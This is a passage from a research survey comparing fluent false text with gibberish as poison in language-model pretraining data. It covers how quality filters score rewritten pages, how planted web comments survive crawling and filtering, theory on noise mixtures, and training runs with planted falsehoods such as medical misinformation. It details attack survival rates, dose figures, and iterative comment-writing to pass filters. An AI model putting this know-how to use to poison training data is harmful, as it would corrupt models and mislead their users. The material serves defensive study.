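The last column gives the share of pages that scored 2 or less before rewriting and passed afterwards. These figures come from the body of the paper. The abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but in the body that figure is for the Mixtral version, so the safest reading is that 5% to 7% of pages went from rejected to accepted. At a stricter cut-off of 4, about 1% of pages still passed the FineWeb-Edu classifier only because they had been rewritten.

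Some scores rose much more than the averages. In one of the paper's examples, a chatty review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it scored 0.52. Rewritten in the third person under a heading, it scored 2.76. Penedo and colleagues round scores before applying their cut-off, so the rewritten review would count as a 3 and enter an educational corpus. A post inviting readers to write haiku rose from just below 0 to 1.79. A lesson plan on binary code, which already read like teaching material, scored 4.17 before rewriting and 4.15 after.

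The researchers sorted pages into 26 domains and took 20,000 from each. The rewritten versions scored higher on average in every domain.

They also checked the grades from Llama 3.1 70B, the large model that the small classifier copies. Three master's students graded each of 100 documents from 0 to 5 using the FineWeb-Edu criteria, and their grades averaged 0.77 points below Llama's. The gap may be smaller for ordinary pages, because the researchers had picked documents where rewriting had changed the classifier's score the most. For pages where style matters most, at least, some of the inflation seems to come from the large model and not just from the classifier.

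The researchers accept that automatic rewriting must have introduced some inaccuracies, but they did not count them, which limits what the experiment shows about false text. The rewritten pages that scored higher may contain more errors than the originals. If they do, the classifiers didn't penalise the errors enough to cancel out the gain from better style.

Language models write in this style more or less by default. *It's All Training* (2026) compared six English corpora with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, and SYNTH, a wholly machine-written corpus, had the highest average score, 2.23. The comparison used only 100 documents from each corpus, and SYNTH was designed as careful training material, not as a sample of what people post online. Its average is also below 2.5, the lowest score that rounds up to a pass, so even polished machine text doesn't pass automatically.

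### From a planted comment to the corpus

The scores above come from documents given directly to a classifier, but a planted text has to reach the classifier first. Graf and colleagues have made the only detailed attempt to follow a planted text through the whole process. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities: that someone can put text on a randomly chosen page, that a crawler and an extraction program will then capture the text, and that the page will survive filtering.

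The researchers looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl snapshot and found them on 3.4%. In their simulation, they replaced existing comments with short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the extraction and filtering steps of the Olmo 3 pipeline. The table traces a hypothetical million pages through these stages.

| Stage | Share that gets through | Left from a million pages |
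|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The last three stages together let through 5.5%, and the whole chain about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) Before the quality classifier runs, the rules on length, symbols and repetition remove more than two thirds of the pages, and the language filters remove most of the rest. The classifier then passes nearly half of what remains.

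Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl documents is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the Olmo 3 corpus. The comparison makes the route look bigger than it is, because a Wikipedia article fills a whole document and a planted comment adds only a few dozen words to one. It also holds only if the attacker posts on every page with comments. In a separate tally, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people post without an account. Graf and colleagues warn that they may have overestimated how many pages are open, since some sites have defences that don't show in the saved page.

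Graf and colleagues do not consider the small gap between planted and ordinary comments significant. A filter that gives one score to the whole page would produce this result, because changing 40 words out of several hundred rarely moves the page across a threshold. The page's score would be much the same whether a planted comment was true, false or silly, as long as it was written in normal English.

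In one example from the paper, the researchers had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write comments for various goals and revise them repeatedly, with feedback on whether each one got through. One comment claimed that there is no gravity in Australia. The page with the comment scored 0.003, about 300 times the threshold of 0.00001 for its topic, so it passed. This shows that a page can pass despite containing an absurd claim in fluent English. It doesn't show whether the false claim lowered the score, because there was no version with a true comment for comparison. The repeated revisions made no significant difference to how many comments got through. If the pages decide most of the outcome, better wording can't help much.

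Survival also depends heavily on how the text gets onto a page. Graf and colleagues looked at automated advertising, which likewise puts outsiders' text on other people's pages. They found no text adverts among more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages, because the adverts load only when a browser runs the page's scripts and Common Crawl doesn't run them. Even when they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, none of the text they could extract had been written by an advertiser. The survival rate for adverts is therefore effectively zero, however fluent the text.

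All of this concerns one pipeline, and other developers' crawlers and filters may give different survival rates.

### What survives when a model rewrites the page

When developers have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose, the rewriting acts as another filter, because whatever the model leaves out never reaches training. Graf and colleagues ran gibberish and fluent claims through the same rewriting step, and their test is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two.

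Researchers took pages that had already passed every filter and inserted one of four kinds of poison into each. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase the pages one paragraph at a time in Wikipedia-like English. They used between 257 and 310 documents for each kind of poison and checked what was left of it with a combination of simple text matching and judgments from GPT-4.1.

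Strings of random characters after a trigger phrase survived in 1.2% of documents, and passages that repeated an earlier sentence word for word survived in 1.0%. Claims that one company was better than a rival survived in 65.3%, but they kept their question-and-answer format only about half as often. When documents paired a trigger phrase with an answer to a harmful request, the harmful content survived in 70.0% of them but the trigger in only 6.7%.

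A rewriting model keeps the meaning of a page and discards things that look like noise. The fluent claims survived this step at about 54 times the rate of the random characters, and that ratio would apply on top of any advantage fluent text already had in the earlier filters. Rewriting therefore protects a corpus rather well against backdoors that depend on an odd string of characters.

The claim that Citroën makes better cars than Renault is an opinion, so there is no particular reason for a rewriting model to correct it. But the model has probably learned the year the Suez Canal opened. If a text gives the wrong year, the model might reproduce the mistake, since it is instructed to paraphrase, or it might silently correct it. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had to tell their rewriting model to keep dates exactly as they were, and Graf and colleagues did not plant any wrong dates. Nobody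 seems to have measured how often rewriting corrects errors or adds them.

The order of rewriting and filtering could matter too. According to Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, earlier projects rewrote only pages that had already passed the quality filter. A developer who rewrote pages before scoring them would give every page, true or false, the stylistic boost that reversed 5% to 7% of rejections in their experiment.

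### True and false versions of one page

The obvious test of whether a classifier responds to truth is to change one fact in each of a few thousand accurate pages and score both versions. Scoring the same pages with their words shuffled would provide a comparison with gibberish. No published study appears to have done this.

Several studies come close to testing whether quality filters pass fluent but false text. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz changed the style of a page and tried to keep its facts, but the test needs false facts in the same style. Godey and colleagues hid known documents in a large collection, an ideal set-up for this test, but all of their documents were correct. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) runs human and machine-written comments through filters modelled on those for pretraining data, including deduplication and classifiers for educational value, but it compares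 the comments by who wrote them, not by whether they are true.

The claim that quality filters favour fluent false text over gibberish is still an inference, though a fairly strong one. The grading instructions mostly reward clear, organised, school-like writing, a description that fits fluent false text but not gibberish. Changing only a text's style moves its score by a few tenths of a point on average, and by more than two points in some cases. In the one step where researchers put both kinds of poison through the same process, almost all the gibberish disappeared.

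It is much less certain that filters treat fluent false text exactly like fluent true text. A single wrong digit in a long page is unlikely to change the page's score. But a page that is wrong throughout might use unusual combinations of words, and the large model that supplied the grades might have marked such pages down. False pages on the web also tend to have other faults, such as sensational headlines or too many adverts, so a classifier may remove many of them for those faults alone. Clean, well-organised false pages planted by an attacker would avoid that penalty.

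A small difference in score would also have a small effect. If false versions scored 0.05 points lower on average, this would mostly affect pages whose true versions scored between 2.5 and 2.55, because rounding makes the FineWeb-Edu cut-off effectively 2.5. The FineWeb-Edu classifier and the pages it scored are both public, so a university group could compare the scores of true and false versions without training a language model.

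## What theory predicts for random noise and for consistent error

Once a planted text passes the filters, the harm it does depends on how a model's predictions respond to a mixture of good and bad training text. Ru and colleagues argue mathematically that the response to gibberish should be small. Their argument relies on gibberish looking different from ordinary writing almost from the first word, so it doesn't apply to fluent false text. Counting how many documents support each answer is a better guide to the effect of fluent false text, and by that measure random and coherent errors seem to do different kinds of damage.

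### A corpus as a mixture

Ru and colleagues start from what statisticians call the Huber contamination model. If $P^c$ is the probability distribution of clean text, $P^n$ that of noise, and $\alpha$ the share of noise, the whole corpus has the distribution

$$P^m = \alpha P^n + (1-\alpha)P^c$$

If $\alpha$ is 5%, a passage drawn from the corpus is noise one time in twenty and clean text otherwise. The formula holds for any kind of planted text.

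Gibberish is a special case because of its prefixes. A prefix is the stretch of text that comes before the token the model has to predict, and Ru and colleagues assume that no prefix ever occurs in both clean text and noise. For gibberish this is nearly true. A random sequence can start with "The", but after a few tokens it no longer resembles anything in clean text. The loss of a model $h$ on the corpus then splits into two parts:

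$$L(P^m,h) = \alpha L(P^n,h) + (1-\alpha)L(P^c,h)$$

Predicting what follows a noisy prefix and predicting what follows a clean one are now separate problems. A model of unlimited size could learn both without getting worse at predicting clean text.

Real models have a limited number of parameters and use the same ones for every kind of text. The proposition that Ru and colleagues prove treats this as an exchange rate. Let $p_c$ be the typical probability that a model trained only on clean text gives to the right next token in clean text, and $p_n$ the same for noise. (Both are $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the model's loss on that kind of text.) Suppose that training on the mixture raises the probability on noise by $\epsilon/k$ and lowers the probability on clean text by $\epsilon$. A large $k$ means that a small gain on noise costs a lot on clean text. For small $\epsilon$, the exchange cuts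 the total loss by about $\alpha\epsilon/(kp_n)$ and adds about $(1-\alpha)\epsilon/p_c$, so it is worthwhile only if

$$\alpha > \frac{kp_n}{p_c + kp_n}$$

Below that share of noise, the model does best to ignore the noise, and its clean predictions don't suffer. Above it, the best model gives up

$$\eta = \alpha p_c - (1-\alpha)kp_n$$

of its probability on clean text. This is always less than $\alpha p_c$, and much less if $k$ is large.

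In one example, Ru and colleagues use a clean loss of 2.9, which makes $p_c$ about 0.055. For random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, $p_n$ is about 0.00002. At 5% noise, the model should ignore the noise completely if $k$ is above about 145. Even if $k$ were tiny, the clean loss could rise by at most $-\log 0.95$, or 0.05 per token, less than 2%. The 0.2% rise they measured would correspond to a $k$ of roughly 130. They also calculated $k$ from their training checkpoints and report that it was significantly greater than 1.

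They apply the same reasoning to models that learn several languages. French is a kind of noise to a model learning English, and the two languages share few prefixes. They calculate that if 55% of a corpus is in a second language, the loss on the first should rise by no more than about 0.1, even with $k$ at 1. A model can learn French without getting much worse at English because the first few words show which language it is reading, whereas the first few words of a wrong encyclopedia entry don't show that the entry is wrong.

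### False text that begins like true text

Correct pages and planted ones both contain sentences that begin "The Suez Canal opened in". Any probability the model gives to 1879 after those words has to come from 1869 or some other continuation.

Ru and colleagues formally assume that clean and noisy text share no pair of a prefix and its next token. False dates satisfy this assumption, since no clean page continues with 1879 and no planted page continues with 1869. But the proof works only if the two kinds of text also share no prefixes, and here the prefixes are identical.

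For a shared prefix $x$, let $\lambda$ be the share of its occurrences that come from planted text. The prediction for the next token $w$ that gives the lowest loss is then

$$P^m(w \mid x) = (1-\lambda)\,P^c(w \mid x) + \lambda\,P^n(w \mid x)$$

The damage at a given prefix therefore depends on $\lambda$, the poison's share of that prefix's occurrences, not on its share of the corpus. Gibberish leaves $\lambda$ at zero after every clean prefix, even if it makes up a fifth of the corpus. Fifty false pages about the canal are a negligible part of a web corpus but could easily be a fifth of the pages that give its opening year.

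### Counting documents

The earlier estimates for trigger phrases and canal dates assumed frequency matching, meaning that a model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the training examples. Minimising loss gives the same result. If 200 documents give one answer and 50 give another, the total loss is $-200\log q - 50\log(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability of the first answer. The loss is lowest when $200/q = 50/(1-q)$, so $q$ is 80%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) also describes pretraining as fitting a model to the distribution of its training text.

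Suppose 200 documents in a corpus give the correct opening year of the canal and someone adds 50 other documents. The added documents might all repeat the same wrong year, each give a different wrong year, or contain only gibberish. The table also covers a more obscure fact that only 5 documents state correctly.

| 50 documents added | Correct in 200: truth | Correct in 200: top wrong answer | Correct in 5: truth | Correct in 5: top wrong answer |
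|---|---|---|---|---|
| One false answer, repeated | 80% | 20% | 9% | 91% |
| 50 different false answers | 80% | 0.4% | 9% | 1.8% |
| Gibberish | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The model gives the truth the same probability whether or not the false answers agree, so its loss on the true answer is also the same. If the model always gives its most probable answer, 50 copies of one falsehood change its answer about the obscure fact, but 50 different falsehoods don't, because the 5 true documents still outnumber those for any one false answer. With different falsehoods, though, the model gives the right answer with only 9% confidence. If it instead samples answers according to their probabilities, it is wrong equally often in both cases.

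Random errors do less harm than consistent ones only if there are many plausible wrong answers. Suppose 200 documents give the correct year for an event and there are 20 plausible wrong years. It would take about 4,000 errors, spread evenly, for each wrong year to appear as often as the correct one, but only 200 if the errors all gave the same year. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so random and consistent errors have the same effect.

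Frequency matching also makes it easy to misread an experiment. Suppose a corpus contains equal numbers of right and wrong answers, with the wrong ones divided evenly among ten versions. A frequency-matching model gives the truth a probability of 50% and each error 5%. The truth would score higher than any single error, although the model has no preference for the truth. This is why Krestnikov compared correct solutions with all the possible errors together.

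### Rare facts

The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes web corpora as extremely uneven, with most knowledge appearing infrequently. The obscure fact in the table is therefore more typical than the one about the canal, though people ask about it less often.

Models know rarely mentioned facts poorly even without any poison. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. On a second set of questions, people who could see the relevant text did best on those with the fewest documents, so those questions were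 not simply harder.

To check that the documents were the cause, the team deleted all the matching documents for a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters on the rest. The model did much worse on questions that had originally had many matching documents, and about as badly as before on questions that had few to remove. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) also reports a strong link, across many languages, between how often a fact appears and whether a model recalls it.

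Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on these errors. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their argument builds on the Good-Turing estimate, which uses the number of things seen once to estimate how much remains unseen. The limit assumes that every statement in the corpus is true. They expect higher error rates when the corpus contains mistakes but don't calculate how much higher.

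Given these results, the table's 100% for gibberish is too optimistic for the obscure fact, because a model may never properly learn something that only five documents mention. The results also support the prediction that false text does the most damage to knowledge of obscure facts. The model has learned the correct answer only weakly, and a few dozen documents that agree on a wrong answer could easily outnumber the correct ones.

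### What to expect from training runs

If counting roughly describes how models learn, gibberish should mainly waste training budget without changing any particular answer. Random errors should make the model less confident but usually leave its most probable answer unchanged. Coherent errors should change answers wherever they outnumber the truth, starting with rare facts.

Held-out loss may show very little of this. An ideal model of the mixture gives every clean document at least $1-\alpha$ times the probability it would have had without the poison, so the document's loss, summed over its tokens, can rise by at most $-\log(1-\alpha)$. At a poison rate of 5%, that is 0.05 for the document, or about 0.00005 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long. This limit applies to fluent false text as much as to gibberish. In the canal example, the wrong year makes the correct date harder to predict, but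 the 50 extra pages make the canal a less surprising subject, and the two effects almost exactly cancel out.

At 5% gibberish, Ru and colleagues measured a rise of about 0.006 per token, over a hundred times this ideal limit. Nearly all of it must therefore come from what the ideal leaves out, such as limited training time and model size.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies containing facts such as a birth date, a university and an employer, then estimated how many bits of this knowledge each model had stored. In some runs, seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, meaning biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other invented people, most of whom never appeared in training. The models saw each useful fact 100 times with or without the junk, so the junk didn't replace any useful text. It still reduced the useful knowledge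 a model could store by a factor of up to 20.

The junk biographies used different names, so they did not contradict the useful ones, and a model of unlimited size could have learned both. The models seem to have wasted capacity on facts that would never appear again because the two kinds of biography looked alike. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker at the start of every useful biography, the loss shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

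Repeated junk about only 1,000 people did no measurable harm. This suggests that random and coherent errors also differ in how much of a model's memory they use. Thousands of unrelated falsehoods may use up capacity that true facts need, while one falsehood repeated thousands of times takes up almost none and does its damage by changing an answer. But this junk wasn't false, and it made up seven eighths of the training data, a far larger share than any poisoning campaign could expect to reach.

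### Falsehoods that stay in their own subject

There is a good argument that fluent false text can't do much general harm. A wrong opening year for the Suez Canal affects a model's answers about the canal's opening, and perhaps a few about nineteenth-century shipping, but it doesn't make the model worse at chemistry. Broad damage would require errors on a great many subjects or in skills that many tasks share.

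Planting errors on many subjects takes a lot of text. According to Kandpal and colleagues, trivia questions often concern facts that appear in 100 to 100,000 training documents. To match 1,000 correct documents for each of 10,000 facts, someone would have to plant 10 million documents. At about 1,700 tokens each, the length Souly and colleagues used, they would total 17 billion tokens, or 0.3% of Olmo 3's corpus. Putting ten falsehoods in each document would cut the total to a tenth, but 10,000 facts are a small part of what a model learns.

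False documents about rarer facts don't obviously do more damage overall. One false document reduces the probability that the model gives the true answer by about 9 percentage points if ten correct documents exist, and by only 0.1 points if a thousand do. But if people ask about subjects roughly as often as they write about them, the better-known fact comes up a hundred times as often, so the total number of wrong answers is about the same. By this reasoning, on text that resembles the training corpus, false documents can't spoil a larger share of predictions than their own share of the corpus. A benchmark full of obscure questions could show a bigger effect.

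Shared skills are different because one mistake can recur in many tasks. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, find no statistical reason for pretraining to produce errors in systematic matters such as arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule instead of memorising each case. Worked solutions that all contain the same mistake would create one. If a model learned from them that minus signs disappear when a term crosses the equals sign, it would get a whole class of problems wrong, including problems that nobody had planted. But correct algebra is also very common, so a poisoner's wrong rule would be heavily outnumbered.

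We can't tell from the number of errors in one area whether they will spread to others. A model trained on thousands of wrong math solutions might learn that mathematical text is unreliable in general, or it might learn only that one kind of worksheet tends to be wrong and still do other mathematics correctly.

### Where counting goes wrong

Counting documents is a crude way to measure support for a fact because, as *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) points out, models usually don't learn facts in isolation. A page that says work on the canal began in 1859 and took ten years supports a completion date of 1869 without mentioning it. The truth may therefore have more support than a count of documents suggests, especially for well-connected facts. A planted falsehood could gain support in the same way if other planted pages contained details that fit it.

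Krestnikov's experiments were motivated by the idea that models favour the shortest description of the data. Random errors have to be memorised one at a time, whereas a false rule can be as short as a true one, so models should favour truth over random errors but not over a single coherent false rule. The results partly fit this. But the theory also implies that a more complicated false rule should do worse than a simple one, and when Krestnikov used false rules that required storing up to 64 constants, the models' preference for correct answers did not increase. The paper keeps the compression idea only as motivation for the experiments.

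The argument by Ru and colleagues compares only the best possible models for a given mixture. As they acknowledge, it leaves out how training reaches those models. It also doesn't cover performance on tasks.

Models may also give some documents more weight than others. In the fine-tuning experiments in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023), models absorbed new statements more readily when they carried a tag that had previously accompanied accurate statements. If pretraining on web text has the same effect, 50 false pages on a site with a record of errors would influence the model less than their number suggests, and 50 on a site that is usually right would influence it more.

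## Training runs with gibberish

At least three research groups have trained the same language model several times, with a different amount of gibberish in the corpus each time. In most runs, the gibberish did little more harm than losing the clean text it replaced, but one group found a kind of gibberish that can ruin training.

### Random tokens in a GPT-2-sized model

Ru and colleagues trained five copies of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on OpenWebText, a corpus of about 8 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit. They trained one copy on clean text only, three on the same text with random tokens making up 1%, 5% or 20% of the total, and the fifth on text with 5% of a more regular kind of noise. Some tokens appear far more often than others in garbled web pages, so the team drew tokens from the whole vocabulary and then made about 100 of them more frequent.

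Each copy trained on about 200 billion tokens, or some 24 passes through the corpus. Held-out loss rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by 1% with 20%. Training did not collapse at any noise level, and longer training kept lowering the loss. The team also trained a 774-million-parameter version with 5% noise. After 100,000 steps its loss was 2.83, compared with 2.82 for a model of the same size trained without noise.

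On text from arXiv and Wikipedia, the noisy models did better than the clean one. Ru and colleagues suggest that a little noise makes a model more robust. The benefit may be related to the 24 passes, since a model trained on the same pages that many times starts to overfit, and noise can reduce overfitting. Developers who make only one or a few passes might not see the benefit.

The team then tested the models on four text classification tasks: two on the sentiment of film reviews, one on the sentiment of customer reviews and one on the topics of newsgroup posts. They froze each model and trained two versions of a small classifier on its internal representation of each text, one a weighted sum and the other a two-layer network.

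| Noise in pretraining | Average accuracy, weighted sum | Average accuracy, two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.16% | 71.02% |
| 1% random | 71.28% | 71.55% |
| 5% random | 71.13% | 70.93% |
| 20% random | 71.26% | 71.26% |
| 5% regular | 69.78% | 71.08% |

The first four rows are practically the same. The error margins on single tasks are as high as 1.3 points, and each row comes from one pretrained model, so differences of a few tenths of a point aren't meaningful.

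The last row is the exception. This model, mentioned earlier, had a lower loss than the one trained on 5% random tokens but classified text less well. The team drew its noise from a bell curve centred on the middle of the vocabulary, so nearly all of it came from about 2,000 tokens, which made it easier to predict. With the weighted-sum classifier, the model was about 1.4 points less accurate than the clean model. Most of the gap came from the sentiment tasks, and on newsgroup topics this model did slightly better than the clean one.

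This is weak evidence that regular noise does lasting damage. The gap disappears with the two-layer classifier, which suggests that the information was still in the model and was only harder to extract with a weighted sum.

### Doses up to 50%

*Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (Guo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests a remedy for noisy data, a short warm-up on synthetic sequences before pretraining. The models trained without the warm-up are useful here because they cover much larger doses of noise. Most had 160 million parameters and trained on C4, a filtered web corpus.

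The team corrupted the text in three ways. In the main experiments they replaced whole 2,048-token sequences with random tokens. They also shuffled the tokens inside windows of 32, and they overwrote spans of 5 to 20 tokens with random ones. With whole-sequence replacement, the model never has to predict a clean word from a garbled context, as in the mathematical argument by Ru and colleagues. The other two methods leave clean and damaged words in the same passage, so the model does have to make such predictions. Guo and colleagues report exact losses in a table only for whole-sequence replacement, and each loss is the average of three runs.

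| Share of noise | Loss after 10,000 steps | Loss after 20,000 steps | Rise over clean at 20,000 | Estimated share of the rise from forgone clean text | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.627 | 3.506 | | | |
| 10% | 3.659 | 3.529 | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| 30% | 3.719 | 3.582 | 0.076 | 0.062 | 0.014 |
| 50% | 3.818 | 3.656 | 0.150 | 0.121 | 0.029 |

The last two columns, calculated from the others, separate displacement from the harm done by the noise itself. The 50% row allows a fairly direct comparison, because a model that trains for 20,000 steps on half noise sees as much clean text as one that trains for 10,000 steps on none. Their losses are 3.656 and 3.627, so the noise itself accounts for 0.029 of the increase in loss. The other 0.121 is displacement, the improvement that twice as much clean text would have brought.

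For the smaller doses there is no matching clean run, but the same figure gives an estimate. If the loss falls by 0.121 for each doubling of clean text, then replacing a share $\alpha$ of the text with noise should raise it by

$$0.121 \times \log_2\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

even if the noise is harmless. At every dose this explains about four fifths of the rise.

The remaining gap in loss probably slightly underestimates the effect of the noise. The half-noise model spread its clean text over twice as many updates as the clean model, which tends to help a model that has seen so little text. Without that help, its loss would presumably have been higher and the gap larger.

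Averages can also hide damage to particular skills. Guo and colleagues trained models of a billion parameters with 0%, 5%, 10% and 15% noise, then tested them on LAMBADA, where a model has to predict the last word of a passage and usually needs the whole passage to do it. Perplexity rose from 114 to 130, 142 and 160. With 5% noise, the loss on that word rose by nearly 3%, much more than any average in the table at a similar dose. On PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, accuracy fell only from 62.7% to 61.6%, which is about as much as separate runs of the same model can differ. The 160-million-parameter model showed no change on LAMBADA at 10% noise and got much worse at 50%. So gibberish may harm the use of long passages more than prediction in general, but the evidence is patchy.

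Guo and colleagues also measured attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. As noisy pretraining went on, corrupted tokens put more of their attention on earlier corrupted tokens. They interpret this as the model learning to predict noise from noise. Random tokens can't be predicted, so the model may mainly be using this attention to recognise that a passage is junk.

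### A baseline for damage per token

Dividing the rise in loss by the dose gives a rough estimate of the harm from gibberish. Each percentage point of noise raised held-out loss by 0.07% to 0.11% in the runs by Guo and colleagues, and by 0.04% to 0.05% in those by Ru and colleagues. The lower figure makes sense if most of the harm comes from losing the real text that gibberish replaces. After 24 passes through a corpus, as in the Ru runs, one pass fewer raises loss only slightly, whereas the C4 models in the Guo runs saw only about a billion tokens and were still learning a lot from each one.

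The increase in loss per percentage point of noise is a better measure than the increase per junk token, because the latter depends almost entirely on the size of the run. In the 20,000-step run with 10% noise, about 130 million junk tokens raised the loss by 0.023. In the GPT-2 run with 5% noise, the model read about 10 billion junk tokens, counting repeats, and its loss rose by 0.006. The increase per junk token was nearly 300 times smaller in the GPT-2 run.

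The damage can also be expressed as wasted training steps. By the doubling estimate, the C4 model with 10% noise finished about where a clean model would have been after 12% fewer steps, and the model with 30% noise about where a clean model would have been after 35% fewer. The main effect of gibberish is therefore to waste a share of training slightly larger than its share of the corpus.

Whether forgone text counts as damage depends on the developer. If a developer has more clean text than it can afford to train on, junk displaces some of that text, though a longer run can make up for it. A developer that trains on everything it has, including the junk, suffers only the damage that isn't due to forgone text, which is between 0.01% and 0.02% of the loss for each percentage point of junk. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, a percentage point is about 59 billion tokens.

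So 0.04% to 0.11% per percentage point is the baseline for comparing fluent false text with gibberish, counting only tokens that reach training.

### Noise that makes training fail

The reassuring result about collapse has a limit. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, tested noise made from a small set of tokens, because real junk such as hash codes uses only digits and a few letters. They inserted it between the words of ordinary documents from the pretraining data of Meta's Llama 4 models. They then looked for divergence, in which the loss climbs and does not recover, and counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its best value for at least 600 steps. They repeated every set-up with 20 random seeds. None of the clean runs diverged.

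At 55% noise, a model with 540 million parameters diverged more often when the noise contained fewer distinct tokens. Whether those tokens were common or rare in clean text made no difference. When the noise contained only five distinct tokens, the same model never diverged at 30% noise and always diverged at 70%. Depth affected divergence far more than width did. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 3 of 20 runs at only 5% noise.

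The failures came with abnormally large attention scores, which can make a model put nearly all its attention on a single earlier token. A known fix called QK-layernorm, which rescales the inputs to those scores, prevented every divergence in the 540-million-parameter model, even at 70% noise. Zhang and colleagues still recommend cleaning the data first, because loss on clean tokens rose with the share of noise even in the stable runs.

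This probably doesn't make gibberish a good weapon. A diverging run is easy to notice, and a developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint, clean the data and add the fix. Repetition filters also catch strings built from five tokens. But the experiments show that the finding that "training did not collapse" applies to random tokens from a large vocabulary in a shallow model, and may not hold for all gibberish.

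### Popular posts with little in them

Low-value posts fall between gibberish and falsehood, because they are readable but teach a model little. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a finished assistant model, on about 1.2 million tokens of Twitter posts, then repeated a short round of instruction tuning. They defined junk as short posts with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes, and compared it with long posts that had none. On hard school science questions, with the model reasoning step by step, accuracy fell from 72.1% with no junk to 71.2% at 20% junk, 69.3% at 50%, 64.1% at 80% and 57.2% at 100%. The untouched model scored 77.2%, so even the long posts did some harm.

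When the researchers instead had GPT-4o-mini pick out sensational or superficial posts, accuracy stayed at about 77% until the mix was entirely junk, when it fell to 67.7%. Much of the harm may therefore come from brevity and popularity rather than poor content. The models trained on junk often answered without reasoning first, which resembles the style of short posts. Nobody checked whether the posts were true. The doses are also very different from those above, because a model trained only on junk in its final stage has a poison rate of 100% for that stage.

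### Small models and the models of 2026

None of these teams pretrained a model larger than 5.2 billion parameters from scratch, and the runs by Zhang and colleagues stopped after about 5 billion tokens. Olmo 3 trained on more than a thousand times as much. The experiments give mixed evidence about what noise would do at that scale. In the C4 runs, noise did proportionally less harm after 20,000 steps than after 10,000. Extra clean text also usually helps less as training goes on, so a long run should lose less when noise displaces clean text. But deeper models were more likely to diverge, and the effect on LAMBADA at 10% noise was clearer in the larger model than in the smaller one.

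The classification tests could also miss a large loss of ability, because a small classifier with thousands of labelled examples can recognise an angry film review from quite crude features. People use current models to write programs, answer obscure questions and carry out long chains of reasoning, in which one bad step can spoil the result. Sentiment and topic classification tests none of these abilities, and a 0.2% rise in average loss doesn't show which of them, if any, has suffered.

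## Training runs with false facts

Gibberish mostly wastes part of a training run. False facts can also change a model's answers to particular questions, and several groups have planted them in known amounts to measure how easily this happens. Some pretrained small models from scratch, with planted text making up as little as 0.001% of the tokens. Others continued pretraining existing models with much higher doses. In nearly every experiment, the models learned the planted claim. There is much less evidence that any model lost general ability, and in most of the studies that seem to show a loss, the same loss appeared after training on true statements.

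### Medical misinformation in The Pile

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a public corpus of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. They sorted its parts by whether an outsider could add false text to them. Most mentions of medical concepts come from PubMed's collections of research papers and abstracts, which they classed as stable because of peer review. A significant share also comes from Common Crawl, where an outsider could add false text because anyone can publish a web page.

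The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes one clean model and six poisoned ones, each with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 31.4 billion tokens. False articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the tokens in the poisoned runs. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, wrote 50,000 misleading articles for each of three areas: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The articles covered ten concepts per area and averaged 600 tokens, or about 30 million tokens per area. At 1%, a run included about 314 million tokens of false articles, roughly ten times the total for one area, so the model probably trained on each article about ten times.

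The team also trained 4-billion-parameter models on 104.7 billion tokens. The lowest dose in the paper, 0.001%, is one million tokens out of 100 billion, or about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation.

To judge harm, the team gave the models short openings, such as the name of a condition followed by "treatment" or "risks", and had reviewers read hundreds of the continuations. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) describes this as a blinded clinical review, meaning that the reviewers didn't know which model had written each passage.

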